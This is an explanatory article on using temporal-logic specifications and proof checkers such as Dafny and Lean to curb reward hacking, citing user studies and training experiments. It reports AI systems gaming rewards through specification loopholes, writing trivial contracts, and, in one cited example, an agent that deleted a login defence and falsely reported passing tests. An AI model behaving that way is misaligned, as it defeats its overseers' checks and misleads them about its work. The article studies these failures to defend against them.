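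Measurements contain noise, so a run of unlucky readings could produce a false bound. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and depends on assumptions about both the noise and the train. Feng and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with a known spread and, in this example, a train that responds linearly to commands. In another example, the slope of the track is unknown, but they assume a limit on how quickly its effect can change along the track. Some assumption of this kind is needed to turn a measurement in one place into a bound for nearby places, and that bound loosens with distance.

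### Calibrating a learned model

Many agents learn a model of the world from experience instead of using handwritten equations. Such a model is least reliable in places the agent has rarely visited, and an optimiser may steer the agent towards those places. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that learned its model mostly in the main corridor. The robot identifies a shortcut as highly rewarding but has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the model predicts that the shortcut is safe, and a proof based on the model would lead to the same conclusion.

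Delgrange argues that current methods for verifying agents during training depend on at least one strong assumption. Some need an accurate, explicit model of everything relevant to safety. Others require the full dynamics to be known and differentiable, so that calculus can describe the effects of small changes in state or action. Methods that avoid both assumptions tend not to scale to large environments. Estimates of how far a learned model is from reality also often assume that the data come from a fixed policy or that the agent has explored everywhere, and neither is true while the agent is still learning.

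The proposed remedy is to calibrate the model continuously. As the agent gathers data, it would keep estimating the model's error in each part of the environment, and the verifier would use these estimates to determine where its proofs apply. It would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had collected enough data there. If traffic patterns changed and the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject risky policy updates or direct the robot to explore the affected area. This method would act earlier than Fulton and Platzer's monitor, which can respond only after a step goes wrong.

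One possible basis is safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every model that is plausible given its data and changes its policy only if the new policy is better under all of them. According to Delgrange, these methods need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments with a fixed dataset. Recent theory extends them to deep learning but doesn't provide practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions. Delgrange's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether calibration can keep up with a learner that searches for the model's mistakes. Corridor data alone also can't bound the error in an unvisited shortcut. The designer has to assume some connection between the two, as Feng and colleagues do for neighbouring stretches of track.

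### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that strong proofs about the physical world need complete rules and detailed data that nobody has. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software follows its specification, but the proof doesn't cover the parachute or a faulty transistor. Proving that a new virus is harmless to people would require an accurate model of the human body and enough measurements of a particular body to run it. Even a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine was built to that design.

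The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies this criticism to a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products are safe for humans. The speaker compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A mismatch can also arise inside the computer, because some proofs treat a neural network's numbers as exact although the hardware rounds them. The speaker considers such proofs irrelevant to the network that actually runs.

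Proponents reply that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove instead of verifying arbitrary ones. Engineers already have approximate models and design rules for safe systems, and AI provers should make the proofs much easier to produce. Engineers can also prove a narrow property instead of a broad one. To prove that a DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, they need a model of the machine, but not of the human body. Similarly, the owner of the cleaning room could bolt the bin to the floor, and would then need to know how strong the bolts are and how hard the robot can push, but not every way the robot might bump into the bin.

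*Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software and tools, and proponents of verification accept that most existing systems can't be verified as they stand. The two sides disagree about how much danger would remain once engineers had verified what they could. Proponents expect verified software and hardware to set hard limits on what any AI system can do. The speaker expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using systems that nobody can verify. The speaker thinks restricting AI to tools wouldn't solve this, because someone would soon put a tool in a loop and let it carry out its own recommendations.

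The accuracy of the model and labels for reward hacking depends on whether the designer can express the unwanted behaviour as a property of something people built. For example, a file system can record exactly which files another team is using and block their deletion, so both the label and the model can be accurate. But an agent rewarded when users approve of its answers may learn to flatter them. To prevent this, the designer would need a label for "misled" and a model of how people respond to flattery.

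## Writing a specification that says what was meant

Premise 1 is that the designer can write the unwanted behaviour as a formula. If the formula is wrong, the robot can still cheat even when the proof is correct, the model is accurate and the labels are reliable. The formula may leave out a behaviour, hold for a trivial reason, or rest on an assumption that the robot can break. The designer may also have misunderstood the formula's operators.

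### What the formula leaves out

A robot that obeys G ¬tip can still take dirt out of an upright bin and drop it back in, for a return of 2.69. Suppose the owner notices this and adds G ¬remove, where the label *remove* is true whenever the robot takes something out of the bin. The robot now does best by clearing the room, which earns the usual 1.68, and then opening the garden door. It digs a unit of soil out of the flower beds and carries it to the bin, and each trip takes six steps:

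1.68 + 0.9²⁶ + 0.9³² + 0.9³⁸ + … ≈ 1.81.

This robot also satisfies F clean and G(dirty → F clean), because it never drops soil on the floor. Honest cleaning becomes the best policy only when the owner forbids leaving the room as well:

| Formulas in force | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tips the bin and re-collects forever | 4.26 |
| G ¬tip | Takes dirt out of the upright bin and drops it back in | 2.69 |
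| G ¬tip ∧ G ¬remove | Clears the room, then digs up the garden | 1.81 |
| G ¬tip ∧ G ¬remove ∧ G indoors | Clears the room, then stops | 1.68 |

Each new formula reduces the extra return from cheating, from 2.58 to 1.01 and then to about 0.14. The harm may not fall with it, since the owner may mind ruined flower beds more than a tipped bin. Three prohibitions are enough only because there are so few ways to get dirt in this room.

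Alechina and Logan illustrate the same pattern with a story about a simulated military drone that earned reward for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes ordered it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. The designers changed the reward to make killing the operator costly, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the orders. (The US Air Force officer who first told this story later said that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation.)

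A formula can also omit the purpose of the task. Manganaris and colleagues consider the requirement "always periodically return to the charging station", written G F charger. A robot that never leaves the station satisfies it. They recommend combining such formulas with an ordinary reward, such as one for collecting and organising objects, so that the robot has a reason to leave. Most existing algorithms instead treat the formula as the whole task.

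Hardware engineers use mutation and coverage checks to search for omissions in a specification. A mutation check makes a small change to a system that meets its specification and runs the verifier again. If every formula still holds, the specification doesn't constrain the part that changed. A coverage check flips a label in one state and tests whether any formula then fails.

For the cleaning robot, a mutation check could start from the honest policy and replace the final "stop" with each of the robot's other actions. Tipping the bin would violate G ¬tip. Opening the garden door would violate nothing, so the checker would report it and the owner could decide whether to forbid it. The owner would also have to read many reports of harmless behavior, since a robot that takes a different route to the same dirt violates nothing either. The checker can only try actions that the model contains,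 so if the model ends at the garden door, no mutation will take the robot to the flower beds.

### Formulas that hold for a trivial reason

Suppose the owner's formula is G(dirty → F clean), and both labels come from a sensor pointed at the floor. The label *dirty* is true when the sensor detects dirt, and *clean* is true when it detects only bare floor. If the robot covers the sensor before the first reading, *dirty* never becomes true. An implication holds whenever its first half is false, which logicians call vacuous truth, so the formula holds however much dirt there is.

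Vacuity is easy to overlook because people naturally write rules in the form "whenever this happens, do that." In Alechina and Logan's specification of proper racing for their boat, each of the four clauses is an implication that begins when the boat touches an arrow tile. The boat has to keep racing after that, but it can satisfy all four clauses by never touching an arrow tile.

Their course also includes a formula for an agent in the video game Minecraft. Whenever it is day and no zombie is near, the agent must pick up gems and take them to a shed when its bag is full. An agent that spends every day standing next to a zombie satisfies this formula without collecting any gems. The course gives "always avoid zombies" as a separate formula, which closes the loophole only if the designer uses both.

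A vacuity check tests for such formulas by replacing part of the formula with something stronger. To check G(dirty → F clean), the verifier replaces F clean with "false", which no run can satisfy. The result, G(dirty → false), means the floor is never dirty. If the verifier can prove this formula too, the original proof did not depend on the requirement to clean.

Engineers at IBM, who developed early vacuity checks for hardware, reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

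In reinforcement learning, the check has to cover the trained policy as well as the environment. The floor in the room can get dirty, but the label never becomes true under a policy that covers the sensor. A person still has to interpret the result, because a robot that prevents all dirt would also pass vacuously.

The vacuity check can also miss a robot that starts cheating later. Suppose the sensor takes one reading before the robot can cover it. The label *dirty* is true at the start, so the robot has to clean the floor once. It can then cover the sensor and ignore any mud that people bring in. The check still passes because *dirty* was true once. The owner could prevent this with G F clean, which requires the sensor to detect a bare floor again and again.

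### Making the assumptions false

Few robots can guarantee success whatever the rest of the world does. If the cleaning robot can't work while people are in the room, no policy can guarantee a clean floor, because the family might never leave. So the owner adds an assumption:

(G F empty) → (G F clean).

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot writes a formula requiring that if the room is empty again and again, the floor must be clean again and again. The robot can satisfy it by parking in the doorway while the family is inside, because the room is then never empty and the formula holds even if the robot never cleans. If the owner compiled the formula into a faithful reward, the robot would receive as much reward for blocking the door as for cleaning, and blocking the door is probably easier to learn.

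Synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small maze. The maze has three columns and two rows, and walls in the outer columns let a robot change rows only in the middle column. One robot starts in the lower right corner and must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot could park in the middle and block the way forever, so the designer assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

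The intended strategy is for the first robot to wait until the second has passed and then go through. The synthesis tool slugs found a different one. The first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the formula is true without the first robot having to reach its own goal in the upper left. If the second robot hesitates at the start, the first parks in the middle column instead.

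Requiring both the assumption and the goal to hold doesn't fix this, because the cleaning robot would then have to guarantee that the family leaves, which it can't do. Majumdar and colleagues add a weaker requirement, non-conflictingness, which says that at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. With this requirement, their algorithm finds the intended strategy for the maze.

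No formula about individual runs can express non-conflictingness. A run in which the family stays in the room forever is acceptable if the doorway was clear and they chose to stay, but not if the robot blocked their way out whenever they might have left. The labels could be the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the family could have left. The algorithm therefore has to build the requirement into the search for a strategy.

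The method works for GR(1) specifications, in which the assumptions and the goals each combine safety properties with things that must happen infinitely often. For these specifications, its running time grows with the square of the size of the game, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

A non-conflicting robot only has to leave the environment some way to fulfil its assumptions, even an unpleasant one. If the model allows people to climb out of the window, a robot that blocks the doorway forever is still non-conflicting. The owner would have to add a separate requirement that forbids blocking the doorway.

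### When people misread the operators

The simplest mistake in temporal logic is to leave out a G. Suppose the owner means G ¬tip but writes ¬tip. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first state, in which the bin is upright. A robot that tips the bin on its first move and keeps tipping it forever satisfies the formula and earns the full 4.26.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found that this mistake is common. They began the project after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience corrected it, although some of them knew the logic. They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students, then tested three more groups on short formulas. The participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

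| Participants | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which a designer has to do, was much harder than reading them. In every group, the most common writing error was a missing G, either at the front of the formula or around one of its parts. The researchers wrote only two formulas each, so their error rate is less certain than the students'. The students could check the grammar of their formulas but not the meaning, and a tool that tested formulas on examples might have caught some of the errors. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, again found mistakes even among experts.

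Students also misread "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud believed that x U y ("x until y") allows y never to happen. Others believed that x has to become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses this second misreading to introduce its work on teaching LTL.

Some of these errors help a reward-hacking agent more than others. Someone who thinks ¬tip U clean lets the robot stand still has written a stricter formula than they realise, which may frustrate them but gives the robot no new way to cheat. A missing G weakens the formula, and a learner can exploit the extra behaviour this allows.

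### Can people spot a formula that allows harm?

A designer who can't write formulas reliably might still be able to recognise a bad one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this on 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each person judged 30 specifications in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to bring a flag home without running into the stationary red robots. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

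They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They did fairly well on good specifications but were wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped.

Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas and decision trees, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did only slightly better than the rest, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

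Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve these results by having people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged each specification good or bad, so guessing would have scored 50%. One group only gave judgments. The others also had to support each answer by drawing runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs to call it good or one losing run to call it bad. Some also received feedback on whether their runs satisfied it.

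Overall accuracy was 65%. The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not significant. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people took. When people who drew runs without feedback failed to notice that a specification allowed a loss, the runs they had drawn were more likely to satisfy it. They had understood the formula well enough to find winning runs, but this didn't show whether there were losing ones.

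One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would prevent it. This is the right way to read a specification for an agent in training, because the agent may be rewarded for doing what the specification was supposed to prevent. Hurley and colleagues suggest that tools could help by showing people edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the formula. A designer could also train an agent in simulation and watch its highest-scoring run that satisfies the formula. Under G ¬tip, that run would show the robot taking dirt out of its upright bin.

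Most participants in both experiments were members of the public with no training in formal methods, and none had practised this kind of judgement. But the specifications were easier than real ones. Siu told MIT News that each was no longer than a paragraph and much shorter than anything in a real system.

### Translating from plain language

Language models can now write the formula from an English sentence, so the designer doesn't have to remember the operators. Researchers usually measure the models' accuracy by comparing the output with a reference formula. Even a perfect score would show only that the model translates sentences as the author of the test does, not that a user's sentence expresses what the user wanted. A user who misreads formulas also can't easily check the result.

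One response is to question the user before translating, as *ClarifySTL* (2026) does with a language-model agent for signal temporal logic. Another is to let the user judge behaviour instead of formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called PICK, which asks a language model for several candidate formulas, computes example runs that satisfy some of the formulas but not others, and asks the user to accept or reject each run.

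Suppose the cleaning robot's owner types "keep the bin upright until the floor is clean", and the model offers three candidates:

- ¬tip U clean, which allows tipping once the floor is clean.
- G ¬tip ∧ F clean, which never allows tipping and requires a clean floor at some point.
- (¬tip U clean) ∨ G ¬tip, which also allows the robot to stand still.

PICK first shows the owner a robot that clears the floor and then starts tipping. The owner rejects this run, which counts against the "until" formula and the version that allows standing still. PICK then shows a robot that stands still, and the owner rejects that too. The version that allows standing still now has two votes against it, so PICK eliminates it.

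To separate the remaining two formulas, PICK shows the owner two runs. In the first, the robot clears the floor and stops, and the owner accepts it. In the second, the robot clears the floor, waits and then tips the bin. The owner rejects it, which eliminates ¬tip U clean and leaves G ¬tip ∧ F clean. The owner has chosen a specification without reading a formula, and has learned that the original sentence was ambiguous.

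Prasad and colleagues tested the tool with 50 people in each group. The most detailed results are for regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. One group chose directly from a list of candidates, while two others judged examples, either with or without the list in view:

| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged examples, list shown | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
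| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The figures are the percentages of people who answered correctly. In the problem about dates, every candidate was wrong, so the right answer was to reject them all. About a quarter of the people who read the list did so, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. For variable names, the difference between the groups was not significant.

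Novices who used PICK did as well on LTL as people with training. That is a modest standard, because Greenman and colleagues found errors among trained people, but it suggests that users can overcome their misconceptions by judging examples.

PICK can't reveal an omission that all the candidates share. None of the three formulas for the bin has a label for the garden, so no example could prompt the owner to think about flower beds. Choosing between candidates corrects misreadings of the owner's sentence, but the owner still has to think of everything the sentence should cover.

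### Refining a formula automatically

Some tools change the formula during training. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) describe in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, works on tasks such as "reach the red region while avoiding the wall, then reach the green region". It treats each leg of the task separately. If the agent's success rate on a leg falls below a threshold, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries four changes in order:

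1. It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has actually reached, and adds places where runs failed to the forbidden area.
2. It adds a waypoint near the middle of the successful runs.
3. It limits the leg to starting points from which the agent has succeeded.
4. It sends the agent through another region that is already part of the task.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. In one test, the target included a blocked room that the agent couldn't escape. Removing that room from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another, the agent kept failing in a narrow passage on the shortest route. AutoSpec added the passage to the forbidden area, and success rose from 30% to 75%. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%, while average running time increased from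 about 240 to 390 seconds.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When the learning algorithm spread its exploration over every leg at once, the agent never completed some legs, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

AutoSpec refines a formula when the agent fails to satisfy it, but an agent that hacks its reward may satisfy the formula every time. Suppose the task is to get six units of dirt into the bin, and the robot does so by digging up the garden. Its success rate is 100%, so AutoSpec doesn't change the formula. The theorem guarantees that refinement won't open a new loophole, but not that it will close an existing one. Refinement also can't loosen a formula that was too strict to begin with.

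### Does verification only move the problem?

All of this supports the central objection to premise 1. A designer who couldn't write a reward function without loopholes now has to write a formula without them, and verification doesn't make that easier. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool will apply whatever property it receives, whether or not the user understood it. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out.

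Training makes a bad formula more dangerous than in ordinary engineering. A gap in a chip designer's formula may let the verifier miss a bug, but the chip wasn't optimised to exploit that gap. A learner that maximises reward within the formula is searching for such gaps, just as slugs searched for any strategy that made its formula true. Language models do the same when they are rewarded for satisfying a weak program contract.

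Proponents have little evidence for their reply that a formula is easier to inspect than a reward function. Manganaris and colleagues describe specifications as more concise and more expressive than rewards, and Alechina and Logan say that declarative specifications mitigate reward gaming. But Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. In Siu and colleagues' own experiment, people were worst at recognising a specification that permits harm, which is the task that matters here.

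Still, neither experiment compared formulas with reward functions, which may be even harder to judge. "One point per unit of dirt in the bin" looks harmless until someone compares a return of 4.26 with one of 1.68. The specifications in the two experiments also had between 17 and 97 symbols, while G ¬tip has three, so people would probably misjudge it less often. Even so, someone can read G ¬tip correctly and still not think of the garden.

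Given two LTL formulas, a program can decide whether they mean the same thing and, if not, produce a run that satisfies one and violates the other. It needs no model of the environment. By contrast, whether two reward functions lead to different behaviour usually depends on the environment and the discount factor. PICK relies on this ability to compare formulas, which gives the designer a practical way to check a formula before training starts.

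A few prohibitions are still easier to write than a complete goal, at least in the cleaning room, and mistakes in them usually do less harm. If the owner forgets a prohibition, the robot behaves no worse than it would have without verification, whereas a badly chosen reward can distort everything the robot does. But Manganaris and colleagues note that complete and correct specifications are harder to write for systems that are harder to model. Prohibitions are therefore easiest to write in places like the cleaning room, where a designer could foresee most of the hacks anyway.

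A designer has less to foresee if the specification lists what the agent may do instead of what it may not. All three hacks in the room depend on picking up dirt that wasn't part of the original mess. The owner could replace the three prohibitions with one formula, G(pick → fresh), where *pick* is true when the robot picks up a unit of dirt, and *fresh* is true if that unit was on the floor at the start and has never been in the bin. The robot can then earn at most five points, and no policy beats the honest policy's 1.68.

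This formula would also have stopped hacks that nobody had thought of, such as emptying a plant pot or taking rubbish from the neighbour's bin. However, the robot would no longer clean up mud that people bring in later. The formula is easier to get right, but the labels are harder because the robot's sensors have to tell one unit of dirt from another.

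## Proof checkers as rewards for language models

Language models are too large for current verifiers to check, but the programs and proofs they write are usually small enough. A checker can accept or reject each one, and training can use the verdict as the reward, so the model learns to write answers that pass.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers attach a contract to each method (procedure), with "requires" clauses that state what must be true of the inputs and "ensures" clauses that state what must then be true of the output. Lean is a proof assistant in which the user writes a proof step by step and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

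Suppose a model has to write a method that returns the largest number in a list. If the only test checks that [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, a program that always returns 5 earns the full reward. A good contract requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Dafny accepts a program only if it can prove both requirements for every non-empty list, so it rejects the program that always returns 5.

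In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that test-based reward hacking arises naturally once agents write more code than developers can read, because the test suite is then the only check left. To measure it, they show the agent tests that try each feature separately and withhold tests that combine features. An agent that has only fitted the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. A contract covers such combinations from the start if it mentions them.

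These contracts are mostly conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single call, not temporal logic. They suit a sorting routine better than a cleaning robot, since G ¬tip applies to everything the robot does, not to a value it returns. Earlier work by Yunhao Yang and colleagues (2023), *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, did use temporal logic. They had a language model write driving instructions, converted these into automata, and used a model checker to count how many temporal-logic specifications each automaton satisfied. They then trained the model further to prefer instructions that satisfied more specifications, and the share satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

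Using the checker's verdict as a reward only encourages the model to write correct programs. But a developer can also run the checker on each finished program and discard any that lacks a proof, so that no unproved program goes into use, whatever the model has learned. This ensures that premise 2 holds for the programs, but not for the rest of the model's behaviour. For example, an agent could delete another team's files while writing a verified program.

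### ARIA's bet on a trusted kernel

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its aims in 2024 were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme's director was David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

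The programme had planned to fund research on specialised AI systems that could use its verification tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing a research team and decided to expand the tools instead. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the specialised systems' abilities anyway.

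Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million was moved and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Under the new plan, ARIA will release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple suggests that AI companies could use tasks such as verifying a firewall to train their next generation of models. The feedback would come from a proof checker's trusted kernel, which Dalrymple considers "much harder for an AI system to 'reward hack'" because the system has to prove correctness in all cases, not just the test cases.

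The program that always returns 5 supports this. But the argument assumes that the kernel is checking the right statement. Ammann acknowledges that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme now studies how people can write and audit these, for example with tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

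### Returning zero for full reward

Tan (2026) tested the claim in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark. The thesis used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, with 618 programming problems for training and 265 held out. For each problem, the model received an English description, a Dafny contract and an empty method to fill in.

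A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if the model had cheated in the crudest ways, by changing the contract or using a command such as `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept anything.

The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Because the reward included partial credit, an average of 0.581 implies that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. By step 500, the held-out average had fallen to 0.539 while the reward on training tasks had risen to 0.752, which suggests overfitting. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier.

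Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that returns 0. Another contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The prompt included the code of that helper function, which computes ab − a − b + 1, and the model wrote a program that calls the helper. Tan calls this specification hacking.

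The first program is worse than the second because it is useless for packing cowbells. The second gives the right answer, and a human programmer might well have written it, but the reward was meant to train the model to find algorithms, and here the model learned to copy one.

Dafny made no mistake in either case, since returning 0 satisfies the contract for every input. Checking every input doesn't help if the contract is too weak. An ordinary test would have been a better reward on this task, because a single example with a non-zero answer would show that the program is wrong. Developers can also use tests and proofs together.

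It's unclear how much of the 58.1% came from such programs. Tan examined the answers to only five held-out tasks, the ones the run had logged. These answers became shorter and more alike during training, which fits the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect was.

### What the filtered runs compare

Tan then removed the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark, the larger collection that the first set came from, on its difficulty, how faithfully its contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from APPS, the collection of programming problems behind the first run. The 82% success rate for Dafny that Tegmark reported in 2025 was measured on the same benchmark, so it also includes many tasks that Tan's filter would reject.

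The thesis then reports a rise in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. These are the final scores of two different systems:

| Run | Model size | Attempts per task | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7 billion | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 7 billion | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, with error messages | 30 billion | up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

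The first two rows give average reward, including partial credit, while the third gives the share of tasks solved within four attempts. The third run also used a newer model with four times as many parameters, which received Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan warns that comparing this run with the earlier ones therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the third run is better evidence that training on verdicts works, because the model and the number of attempts stayed the same.

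The error messages seem to have contributed little. In the logged held-out runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In 52.5% of the logged training runs that began with a failure, the model went on to submit empty or nearly empty edits.

Filtering also made learning harder. Tan used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the task. With K answers that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is

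1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For eight answers, this is over 99% if p is 50% but only about 8% if p is 1%. In the first run, easy tasks and weak contracts had let the reward rise quickly early in training. Without them, the reward was a better measure of skill, but the model received much less of it.

More detailed feedback could help. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual steps of a Lean proof as well as the final verdict. It treats the steps before the first error as progress and everything after it as worthless, on the assumption that a proof can't recover from that error. But partial credit has risks. In Tan's first run, the 0.1 reward for compiling drew the model towards templates that compiled but proved nothing.

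Faulty statements are common in Lean too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including theorems with counterexamples and theorems with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

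### When the model writes the contract

In Tan's experiment, the model could exploit only existing weak contracts, but a model that writes its own contracts can also create new weak ones to exploit.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) trained models to add contracts to finished Dafny programs. Dafny checks whether a program satisfies its contract, but every program satisfies a trivial contract such as `ensures true`. When passing this check was the main reward, more contracts passed as training went on, but fewer were as strong as the reference contracts in the dataset. The models had learned to replace clauses that Dafny couldn't prove with trivial ones.

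Their countermeasure is an extra reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference. Dafny checks two implications:

1. Any input that the reference contract allows, the new contract allows too.
2. For those inputs, any output that the new contract allows, the reference contract allows too.

If the reference for the largest-number method requires that no number in the list is larger than the result, the contract `ensures true` fails the second check, because it would allow the result 3 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. A contract that keeps this requirement and adds that the result must be in the list passes both checks. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. On a harder set of programs composed from several functions, 14.0% of the largest model's first attempts produced a contract that Dafny could verify, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement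 learning.

This approach relies on the reference contracts, which a language model also wrote. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that such an item exist if the answer is "found", so a program that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. A model trained in the style of *Re:Form* added the requirement that the answer be "found" if the first item has that name, but ignored the other items. Its contract was already stronger than the reference, so it received the full reward, and a more complete contract would not have earned more.

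Huang and colleagues instead reward contracts for ruling out wrong outputs. They run the program on some inputs and replace the results with wrong ones. For the largest-number method, they pair the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list, for which their program returns −1, with 99. A contract that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rejects one of these four pairs. A contract that covers all lists and also requires the result to be in the list rejects three. Rejecting the fourth requires a clause about empty lists. In the named-item example, the reference contract rejected two of eight wrong outputs, the *Re:Form*-style contract rejected five, and the one from SpecRL rejected all eight.

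A contract earns up to 0.5 for the wrong outputs it rejects and 0.5 for passing the earlier stages: 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for compiling and 0.3 for verification. Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to contracts with such empty clauses, or to answers that alter the program.

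They compared the methods on 232 programs unlike those in training, with eight attempts at each:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Programs with a verified contract | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| With the *Re:Form*-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| With the SpecRL reward | 16.8% | 27.0% |

SpecRL's gains of 50% and 26% are relative, and the absolute rates remain low. The last column must also include contracts that failed verification, since its figures are higher than the share that passed.

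Both halves of the reward were necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification part for a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs its contracts rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of the contracts passed Dafny than before reinforcement learning. At the extreme, the contract `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong.

Both methods take the program as given, so they measure how well a contract describes what the program does. If the program is wrong, an accurate contract describes the mistake. For example, the most accurate contract for the Cowbell Packing program that returns 0 is that the result equals 0. A contract can catch that kind of hack only if it comes from the task description.

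### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, October 2026) applied this approach to a related problem, coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. No program that follows the description can pass the tests, so the agent has an incentive to cheat. In one example, the description required a defence against hijacked login sessions, but an altered test failed when the defence was present. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

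SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before any agent starts work, using language models for the first three of its steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended behaviour.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
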